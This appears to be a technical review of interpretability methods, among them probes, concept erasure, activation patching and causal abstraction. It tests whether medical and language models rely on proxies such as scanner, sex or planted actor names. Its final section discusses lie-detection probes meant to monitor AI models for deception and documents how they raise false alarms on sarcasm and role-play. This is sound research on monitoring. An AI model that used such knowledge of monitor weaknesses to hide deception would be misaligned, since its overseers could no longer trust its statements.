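A flexible probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also built a *control task*, which gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can only do well on this task by memorising the tags. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

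*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control can be a rather trivial task, unlike real language, where "love" may be a noun or a verb. A control can also test for a specific proxy, such as position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the text. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions do well, so its AUC serves as a proxy-only baseline. The real probes' AUC is higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. Shuffling disease labels among scans from the same scanner would test a disease probe in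 the same way.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. But the network may not use that property.

### Dividing up the variance

One way to get better evidence of whether the model uses the proxy is to compare the probe's weights with those of the network's output layer. *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probe's R² by |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the two sets of weights. In the example with two numbers, the output weights (1, 1) and the probe's weights (1, −1) are at right angles, so the scanner scores zero even though the probe predicts it perfectly. In a model that identified heavy drinkers from brain scans, sex scored 0.35, the highest of eight variables.

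This method still examines one variable at a time, so anything that correlates with sex will tend to get a high score too. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, instead divide the variance of a layer among all the listed variables at once:

1. Run the network on held-out inputs with labels for the outcome and for every *concept*, meaning each variable the model might rely on. Standardise the concepts, the outcome and the activations.
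2. Find the weighted sum of concepts and outcome and the weighted sum of activations that have the highest covariance with each other. Subtract this pair from the data and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the concepts and the outcome, starting with the one that has the largest weight. It gets all the variance it shares with the others, and each later one gets only what it adds.
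4. Add up the shares. Together with the unexplained part, they come to 100%.

To test the method, the researchers trained skin-cancer classifiers on photographs, with a picture of a microscope lens pasted into some of the melanoma images. One classifier, the clean model, was trained without the lens. They then audited it on data in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma increased from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON's score for the lens never exceeded 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe's score rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total over 18 variables. The probe was probably detecting the model's response to melanoma, as in the hospital example. Both clean and shortcut models encoded the lens in their early layers, since it was in the pictures, but only the shortcut model carried it through to the output.

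In simulations with known shares, ICON's error in two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors are substantial, though smaller than the 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives.

The researchers then applied ICON to a model that detects binge drinking from the brain scans of middle-aged and older people with 60.0% accuracy. Sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and once ICON had accounted for sex, the outcome explained almost nothing more. When the researchers retrained the model on a subsample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which removed two thirds of its lead over chance. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop. A proxy-only baseline would also have been a reason to suspect that the model relied on sex. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23, so with equal numbers of drinkers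 and controls and of men and women, a rule that used only sex would be right about 61.5% of the time.

The second model predicted age from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON assigned about 77% of the variance in its output to age and less than 1% to the 30 other concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. The linear probe instead ranked employment status highest among the other concepts, probably because retired people are older. In a conditional independence test on eight concepts, the predictions depended on three of them beyond age, the same three that ICON had ranked highest.

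The 77% mostly restates the model's accuracy, so it is less reassuring than it looks. The output is a single number, so age's share is essentially the squared correlation between predicted and true age, and the model's R² was 0.75. The 22% that the listed concepts don't explain is largely prediction error. Researchers hope that such errors reveal unusually fast brain ageing, but the errors could also come from noise, an unlisted proxy, or a listed proxy that the model encodes nonlinearly. ICON can't distinguish between these explanations.

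ICON can also attribute an unlisted proxy's influence to the outcome. Suppose the hospital's model detects only the scanner, and the scanner isn't on the list. Scanner and disease have a squared correlation of 0.51, so ICON would assign 51% of the output to the disease and leave 49% unexplained, even though the model doesn't detect lesions. A badly measured proxy could cause a smaller error of the same kind. Because ICON measures only correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend following up its results with targeted tests.

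### Erasing the proxy

An intervention would be to remove the proxy from the representation and see what happens to the output. This is called *concept erasure*. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published a popular method in 2020, *iterative nullspace projection*:

1. Train a linear classifier to recognise the scanner from the representation h. Call its weights w.
2. Replace every h with h − w (w·h)/(w·w), which removes the component along w.
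3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat until it does no better than chance.

In the two-number example, a patient with a lesion has h = (2, 0) on the portable scanner and (1, 1) on the fixed one. The classifier's weights are (1, −1), so step 2 turns (2, 0) into (1, 1) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged. The two scans now have identical representations, and the disease score is still 2 for both.

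Repeating these steps can remove many directions, along with much else that the network uses. *LEACE*, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the repetition. If the average representation is the same for both scanners, a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't get a lower loss than a constant guess. LEACE equalises the averages with the smallest possible change, measured by mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, removes the direction that correlates with the scanner, and undoes the rescaling.

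In *amnesic probing*, from a 2021 paper by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, the tester feeds the edited representation through the rest of the unchanged network. If the predictions change more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, the network was probably using the erased information. The remaining performance matters more here, because if the score still separates sick from healthy patients with the scanner erased, the network relies on more than the scanner. The tester should compute the AUC within each scanner, because a score that is uncorrelated with the scanner can still rank patients by scanner, as happened with the adjusted scores earlier.

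This inference fails if the network can still recover the proxy nonlinearly. Suppose an activation is always 0 on the fixed scanner and equally often 1 and −1 on the portable one. Its average is 0 on both, so LEACE removes nothing, but a later layer that takes the absolute value can distinguish the two scanners perfectly. This problem is common in practice. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network could still predict patients' sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91 after linear removal. Erasing the proxy at the second-to-last layer limits the problem, because only a linear step follows.

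Erasure can also remove the disease signal. The layer in the earlier example contains only a perfect disease detector, with the value 1 for diseased patients and 0 for healthy ones. Its average is 0.80 on the portable scanner and about 0.09 on the fixed one. A linear method can equalise these averages only by giving every patient the same value, so disease detection falls to chance. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model relied on the scanner. Fitting the eraser on a matched set of patients would prevent this, since the averages there are already equal.

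Removing random directions doesn't control for this kind of damage. In a representation with 768 dimensions, a random direction carries about 0.13% of the variance on average, and the erased direction may carry far more. Choosing control directions with similar variance helps. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its later layers. If performance recovers, the erasure probably destroyed little else that mattered.

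### Removing the length of a text

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used a simple form of erasure to check a probe. They wrote workplace chats in which one participant supports an estimate with either a sound statistical method or jargon that doesn't fit the task. They trained a linear probe on layer 8 of the language model OLMo 3.1 32B to tell the two apart on one of three topics, then tested it on another. Its average AUC was 0.92.

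The chats with unsuitable jargon were shorter on every topic, by 5 to 41 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of one). Length alone had an AUC of 0.81 when the topics were pooled, and 0.49, 0.85 and 0.94 on the separate topics. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to find the direction in the representation that encodes length, removed it and trained the probe again. The retrained probe had an average AUC of 0.79.

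Pradhan and Goley conclude that the representation contains substantial information beyond length, which seems right. But the 0.79 isn't comparable to the 0.81, because only the probe had to transfer to a new topic. A rule that treats shorter chats as suspect would transfer with an AUC of about 0.76, the average of the three separate figures, so the probe's original 0.92 is well above what length explains. Removing the length direction reduced the probe's lead over chance by about 30%.

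They repeated the exercise with the share of technical terms, and the AUC fell only to 0.89. They note that removing one direction leaves related features, such as punctuation or the number of sentences, and that the probe may be detecting whether the jargon suits the topic. (Probes meant to detect lying need similar checks.) These results don't show that the model *uses* the distinction, so they also ran a form of activation patching, which swaps internal activations and measures how the output changes.

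### Encoded race in chest X-rays

Glocker and colleagues looked for signs that disease detectors use the information about race that they encode. They trained networks on two large collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and set the cut-off for "no finding" so that the networks wrongly cleared 20% of patients overall. Among Black patients, the rate was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. A network that detected race and classified Black patients differently because of it could produce such a gap.

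But the groups also differed in age and in how common disease was. Resampling the test sets to even out these differences lowered the rates for Black patients to 20% and 21%. On the original test sets, a network trained on the other collection produced similar gaps. Both results suggest that most of the gap came from the mix of patients in the test data. Some of the difference remained for effusions. On the resampled CheXpert data, the network found 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. The cause could be race or something related to it that the resampling didn't balance.

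To study the representation more directly, Glocker and colleagues suggest training one network to predict disease, sex and race together, and checking whether the features for these tasks point in similar directions. They also tested whether probes could predict race from the features of a network with random weights and of one trained only on everyday photographs. If such a probe does well, training on disease can't be the reason its network's features reveal race.

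Kim and colleagues measured both how well representations encode patient attributes and how much classifiers use them. They took representations of 230,697 X-rays from six general-purpose networks and, for each of 24 patient attributes, used linear regression to remove the part of the representation that the attribute predicted. They then retrained a linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, such as fluid in the lungs, and recorded how much its AUC fell.

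| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The attribute that was easiest to read from the representations contributed almost nothing, while heart failure, which was harder to read, contributed the most of the 24 attributes. The log odds ratio between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in the losses. A nonlinear version of the removal, tested on five attributes with random directions as a control, gave the same ranking.

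The loss for heart failure doesn't indicate a shortcut. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and often comes with an enlarged heart, so removing it also removes part of what the classifier is supposed to find. The small losses for sex and race don't rule out that a finished model uses a linear trace of either, because Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier each time.

They also found that unequal performance across racial groups is poor evidence that a model uses race. The gap in AUC between the best and worst of four racial groups averaged 0.071, and removing race only reduced it to 0.070.

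### Zeroing weights in a dementia model

A tester can also disable the weights that seem to handle the proxy, instead of editing the representation. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, did this with BERT, a language model, using transcripts of people describing a picture. They trained one copy of BERT to recognise dementia and another to recognise the speaker's gender. They then found the weights that had changed most in both copies and set them to zero in the dementia model.

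In one experiment, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and the test data reversed this. Zeroing 10% of the weights lowered the area under the precision-recall curve only from 0.82 to 0.80, but it shrank the difference between men and women in false positives (healthy people classified as having dementia) from 0.22 to 0.03. This suggests that the model used gender but also had a signal other than gender.

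The evidence for the second part is stronger. After the change, the model still ranked patients well in test data where gender was misleading. The smaller gap in false positives is harder to interpret. Zeroing weights may lower all the scores, so that fewer people of either gender cross the cut-off, and the gap would then shrink even if the model still used gender. The sample is also small. A test set of 150 with this mix has only about 12 healthy women, so misclassifying one of them changes the false positive rate for women by about 8 percentage points.

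Sheng and colleagues zeroed weights that had changed a lot for both gender and dementia, so these weights weren't dedicated to gender either. When they instead removed every weight strongly associated with gender, the model detected dementia less well. They also note that they had to reuse many transcripts because the datasets were small.

### Varying how strongly the network encodes age

Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a disease detector uses age as a shortcut when age is also a real risk factor. Removing age might lower accuracy even in a model that uses it properly, so they looked at fairness instead. They count age as a shortcut if encoding it more strongly makes the model less fair without improving its performance much.

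Their method, *shortcut testing*, adds a second output to the network that predicts age from the same representation. During training, they multiply the age output's influence on the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the representation encode age more strongly, and a negative factor makes it encode age less strongly. They trained five networks with each of 25 factors. For every network, they measured the age probe's error and the model's unfairness, defined as how much the rates of correct and false alarms changed with patients' age.

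If a model uses age as a shortcut, networks with a larger age error should be fairer, so the correlation between age error and unfairness should be negative. The researchers tested this on the original effusion data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusions and one with almost none. They also tested a skin-disease model on acne.

| Training data | Age difference | Correlation | P |
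|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The method found the shortcut that the researchers had strengthened and found none in the balanced data. The results also showed that a probe alone reveals little about whether a network uses age. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of patients' age if the training data were balanced and by 47% if they were biased.

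In a separate test on enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race more strongly were less fair (correlation 0.469). The sign is reversed because a higher number here means stronger encoding. Some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original.

Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no clear sign of a shortcut in the acne model, which encodes age strongly and performs unequally across ages. The evidence for their conclusion is weak. The acne model's correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they count as a shortcut in the effusion data, and the reported P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. The P value also depends on how many networks the researchers train, so training more could make the same correlation significant. As they acknowledge, the test doesn't measure how strong a shortcut is. It also describes a family of retrained networks, of which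 the hospital's own model is only one possible member.

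## Swapping internal activations to measure what drives the output

A tester can also study the hospital's own network without retraining it. *Activation patching* means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in output. Researchers have mostly used it on language models, where it's easy to write two inputs that differ by a single word.

### Three runs and one number

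Each layer of such a model has several *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another, and an *MLP*, a small network that processes each word position separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers read. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Run the model on a *clean* input, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
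2. Run it on a *corrupted* input, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. The model recomputes everything that comes after it.

If the third run gives "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

The output is usually a *logit difference*. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 3.0 makes the first answer about 20 times as likely as the second. The effect of a patch is then

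normalized effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean output.

Suppose a model labels film reviews as positive or negative. In its training data, the actor Smith appeared only in positive reviews and the actor Jones only in negative ones. The clean input, a positive review that mentions Smith, gives a logit difference between "positive" and "negative" of 3.0. The corrupted input, a negative review that mentions Jones, gives −1.0. Patching one attention head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the corrupted run's difference to 1.4, so the normalized effect is (1.4 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.6.

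The tester repeats the third run for every head and MLP. Choosing the components with the largest activations would be quicker but less reliable. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) tested both methods on small networks with known components, in a setting where activation size was misleading. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap with the true set was 0.80 for the components found by patching and 0.48 for those chosen by size.

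### Four inputs instead of two

The effect of 0.6 doesn't reveal whether the head carried the actor's name or the sentiment of the review, because the two reviews differ in both. To separate them, the tester needs four inputs: a positive and a negative review, each in a version with Smith and a version with Jones. Suppose the logit difference is 0.6 for the positive review with Jones and 1.4 for the negative review with Smith. The tester then patches the same head into the negative review with Jones from each of the other three:

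| Source of the activation | Output for the source | Patched output | Normalized effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review, Smith | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Negative review, Smith | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Positive review, Jones | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |

The head has its full effect when only the name differs and no effect when only the sentiment differs, so it carries the name. If these results had been reversed, it would have carried the sentiment.

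For X-rays, the four inputs would be images with and without a lesion from each of the two scanners. These are much harder to get than four reviews, and the tester may have to generate some of them.

Even before any patching, we can tell from the four outputs that the model uses both the name and the sentiment. Changing only the name moves the output by 2.4, and changing only the sentiment moves it by 1.6. Patching also locates where the model handles each one, which makes it possible to disable one and keep the other.

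### Why the effects don't add up to 1

In the reviews above, 0.6 of the change in output goes through a name head and the other 0.4 through the sentiment. With other inputs, it is often wrong to attribute the other 0.4 to the sentiment. If the clean and corrupted inputs differ only in the name, the whole change in output is due to the name, and the 0.4 went through other components that also carry the name.

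Effects can also overlap. In Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the total effect has three parts:

total = effect through the component + effect through everything else + interaction

Measuring them requires a fourth run, on the clean input but with the component's activation taken from the corrupted run. Suppose this run gives 2.0 in the example. The effect through the head is 1.4 − (−1.0) = 2.4, and the effect through everything else is 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0. These sum to 5.4, but the total effect is 4.0, so the interaction is 4.0 − 5.4 = −1.4. The head accounts for 0.6 of the total effect, the rest of the model for 0.75, and the interaction for −0.35.

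The size of a component's effect therefore depends on the direction of patching. Restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run, called *denoising*, gives an effect of 0.6 here. Putting a corrupted activation into the clean run, called *noising*, lowers the output from 3.0 to 2.0, an effect of 0.25. Two of the X-ray models from earlier are extreme cases. Suppose one head detects the "portable" label and another detects the lesion. The clean image has both and the corrupted one has neither.

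| The model answers "diseased" if it detects | Effect of restoring the label head | Effect of corrupting the label head |
|---|---|---|
| either one | 1 | 0 |
| both together | 0 | 1 |

It is worth both corrupting and restoring heads, because a tester who only corrupts them would conclude that the first model ignores the label, and one who only restores them would conclude the same about the second.

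Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared how the two swap directions rank a model's attention heads. In the language model GPT-2 small, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the clean and corrupted sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 on a task where the corruption replaced every name in the sentence. They also prove that the interaction is small if the input change barely affects the component or the rest of the model, and zero if the later layers respond linearly.

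### A planted shortcut in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, built a real version of the film example. They trained GPT-2 to classify about 25,000 short extracts from film reviews. In 0.3% of them, 72 reviews, they inserted the name of a "good" actor if the review was positive or a "bad" actor if it was negative. They then tested the model on about 10,000 other reviews, each with the original name and with both planted names. Converted from their accuracy figures, these are the shares that the model called positive, averaged over four training runs:

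| | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 66.6% | 30.1% | 12.6% |

Swapping the good actor for the bad one lowers the share by 42 points among positive reviews and 54 among negative ones. With the name held fixed, positive and negative reviews still differ by 30 to 42 points, so the model relies on more than the name. When 1% of the training data contained a planted name, the model relied on it almost completely and misclassified every review with a misleading name.

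To find the components responsible, the researchers took 200 positive reviews that mentioned the bad actor and paired each with a copy that replaced the actor's name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens. They used *path patching*, a variant that also controls which later components receive the swapped activation. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect on the label, and one had a much larger effect than the other two. These heads got their information mainly from MLPs at the position of the name, especially the one in the first layer.

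This set of components, or *circuit*, accounts for more than half of the shortcut's effect. Replacing a random name with the bad actor's lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Keeping the random name but patching in the circuit's activations from the bad actor's version lowered it by 11.0 points. On negative reviews, the bad actor's name raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and patching the circuit raised it by 11.4. The rest of the name's effect must take other routes through the model or depend on interactions.

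Finally, they disabled the heads that write the label. A misleading name then lowered accuracy by 6 points on average, down from 30. On reviews that kept their original names, accuracy changed by less than one point. This is good evidence that the model can classify reviews without these heads, and that the heads do little besides respond to the planted names. It doesn't show that the rest of the model uses sentiment, because positive and negative reviews may differ in other ways, such as a rating quoted in the text. A pair of reviews that differ only in the opinion they express would test that. The model also still relies on the shortcut to some extent, since the good actor's name lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

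### Choices that change the result

Much of the research on patching uses unfinished sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John were out shopping, and John handed the milk to". The model should complete this one with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass on where it appears, and *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. Zhang and Nanda used this circuit to test how much patching results depend on the experimenter's choices.

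Researchers can corrupt the input by adding random noise to the model's encoding of a word or by replacing the word with a similar one. In normal sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. With noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. With a replaced word, they behaved normally but picked the other name. Restoring the heads that signal the position of the repeated name then recovered the full logit difference with replacement, but only 0.49 of it with noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information, much as a black rectangle can disrupt an image model. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement where possible.

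They also advise against measuring effects in probabilities, which can hide components that hurt performance. If the correct name has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, even a very harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. For this reason, measuring probabilities failed to detect one of the two heads known to work against the correct answer, while measuring the logit difference revealed it. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any head that makes all names more likely.

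What the patch traces depends on which word is corrupted. When the researchers changed the second "John", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every method detected all three. In the film example, a pair that differs only in the name can't locate the heads that handle sentiment, so the tester needs a second search with a pair that differs only in sentiment.

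Patching several layers together can make an effect look more concentrated than it is. In one test of factual recall, patching blocks of three to ten adjacent MLPs produced peak effects 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately.

Keeping the two inputs as similar as possible reduces the interaction, but it can also hide components. If the corrupted version of a sentence about Mary and John only swaps one name for the other, a name is still repeated, so heads that detect repetition behave much the same on both inputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that four heads of one type then drop out of the 26 highest-ranked, including one that ranks second when the corrupted sentence has three unrelated names.

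### Backup components

*PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to the method for non-experts, explains that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere, and may have been in the patched component too. Restoring the strongest name mover head in GPT-2 small in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting the same head in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss.

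Some heads contribute little until others are disabled. Disabling the name movers raises the effect of corrupting one backup head from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are disabled. Knocking out all 144 heads in the model does less damage (3.68) than knocking out only the 26 in the circuit (4.75), because the other 118 heads shift the output towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

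Disabling the heads that carry a proxy and seeing no change is weak evidence that the model ignores the proxy, because backup heads may take over. It is better to disable the heads in groups, then search the damaged model again for heads that respond to the proxy. There are too many possible groups to try them all. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had an idea of what the name mover heads did and disabled them all together.

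### Patching a single direction

A head or layer usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers also patch a single direction within its activations. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch changes only the component along v:

patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the one from the other input. *Distributed alignment search*, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, finds v by adjusting it until the patch changes the output as intended.

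Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that such a direction may work even though the model doesn't normally use it. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and the second is connected but is 0 for every input, so only the third carries the signal. If x = 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit would give the same output, but this patch leaves that unit unchanged. Instead, the variation in the first unit makes the second unit nonzero, which changes the output.

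They found something similar in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once in one layer's MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. If the logit difference drops by more than 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
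| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the direction in the MLP has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly *helps* the model get the right answer. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP have no connection to its output, so a search for an effective direction can use a lot of variation that doesn't reach the output. The researchers found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. The direction in the residual stream, unlike the one in the MLP, passes these checks.

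Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this is not an illusion. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction may have a disconnected part. When they remove that part from the third unit's direction in the small network, the patched output drops from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees carries the signal.

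That calculation leaves the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov's team did in their code, restores the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. Rescaling does the same for the suspicious direction, so the test can't tell the two directions apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles.

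Wu's team also criticise the evidence from GPT-2 in their reply. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They note that a percentage drop in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%. Makelov's team answer that the model normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, so halving the logit difference is a large effect for one component, and three such components could flip the answer.

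Both sides are right about different questions. Patching the direction shows that it *can* control the output. Patching the whole MLP suggests that it doesn't do so in ordinary runs, which is what matters when asking whether a model uses a proxy. A tester who finds a direction for the scanner should therefore also patch the whole component and check that the effect remains.

### Matching the network to an algorithm

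Researchers sometimes want to test a complete explanation, such as "one head reads only the actor's name, and the rest of the model reads the review". In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed *causal scrubbing* to do this. The tester replaces each activation with one from a random input that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct. In this example, the head's activation would come from another random review that mentions the same actor. If accuracy drops, the head was carrying something besides the name. If accuracy holds, the explanation passes the test, although a more detailed one might pass too.

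*Causal abstraction* states the goal more formally. A network implements an algorithm if swapping a variable in the algorithm and swapping the matching activation in the network always lead to the same answer. Such a swap is called an *interchange intervention*, which is another name for an activation patch. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search, this map is a rotation.

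A sufficiently flexible map makes the test meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that essentially any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it if the map is unrestricted. The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps all the information about the input and can produce every possible output. A flexible map can then recover both inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer.

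The proof shows only that such a map exists, but training also found one. On the sentences with two names, a nonlinear map reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. A linear map reached near-perfect accuracy only on a fully trained model.

Limiting the map to linear functions therefore helps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a variable of this kind stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks store some that way.

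Even a linear map can make a model appear to use a feature that it only encodes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a made-up rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine ones take "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model does encode the subject's gender, and a separate direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map that joins the two makes gender appear to determine the verb. With such a map trained on the language model Pythia-1B, swapping activations between sentences about men and women strongly affected the verb. Tests of proxies need to avoid this mistake, because a model may encode the scanner without using it.

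Their second example is less obviously wrong. An existing benchmark had suggested that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by first working out whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found it. When its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, is swapped into 27 + 64, the model should answer 81 instead of 91. Yet removing the two dimensions used by the map lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues caution that other components may have compensated for the loss. But they could also use the carry signal to make the model add or subtract numbers other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

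Plotting the activations gave another warning sign. In both examples, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. In the same analysis of the real rule, that singular subjects take singular verbs, the two directions lined up.

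## Checking lie-detection probes in language models for surface cues

A lie detector is a probe that is meant to tell from a language model's activations whether the model is lying, which usually means stating something it believes to be false. If it worked, it could monitor AI systems with little computation, even where nobody can check the statements themselves. The probes discussed so far were tools for examining a model, but people want to act on a lie detector's score, so testers have to check it for proxies just as they would a disease model.

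One common type is the *instruction-pair probe*, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train it:

1. Write two *system prompts*, the instructions a model gets before the user's first message. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other to pretend to be a deceptive one.
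2. After each prompt, insert the same sentence as the model's response, for example a fact about blue whales.
3. Record the activations, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't use whether the sentence turns out to be true.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which of the two prompts preceded the sentence.

The model never lies in this training data, because the researchers supply its responses. The probe learns to recognise the instruction to deceive, and the researchers hope it will also respond to real lies. Goldowsky-Dill's team reported AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading.

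Besides the instruction itself, such a probe could be detecting role-play, since a model told to deceive is playing a part. It could also be responding to a tone or topic that often goes with deception, or to falsehoods that aren't meant to fool anyone, such as jokes. Even crude features of the wording can help tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.715 for this task using just six features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations.

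### Honest texts that look deceptive

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran a negative control on two of Goldowsky-Dill's probes for the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was an instruction-pair probe, and the other was trained on role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. The test texts keep features that often accompany deception, but the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so any text a probe flags is a false positive.

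Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the texts in which the model was sarcastic, played a game of "wrong answers only", or recited a line as an actor, such as one playing a student who says that his grandmother had urgent surgery. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of the texts and the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%. Both probes flagged fewer than 36% of the texts in which the model spoke as a newly arrived alien or paraphrased or translated someone else's lie.

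Some of these alarms are errors only if the probe is supposed to detect an intent to deceive. A sarcastic remark that nobody has heard of the *Mona Lisa* is false, so a detector of false statements might reasonably flag it. Flagging the recitals is harder to justify, because the actor isn't asserting anything.

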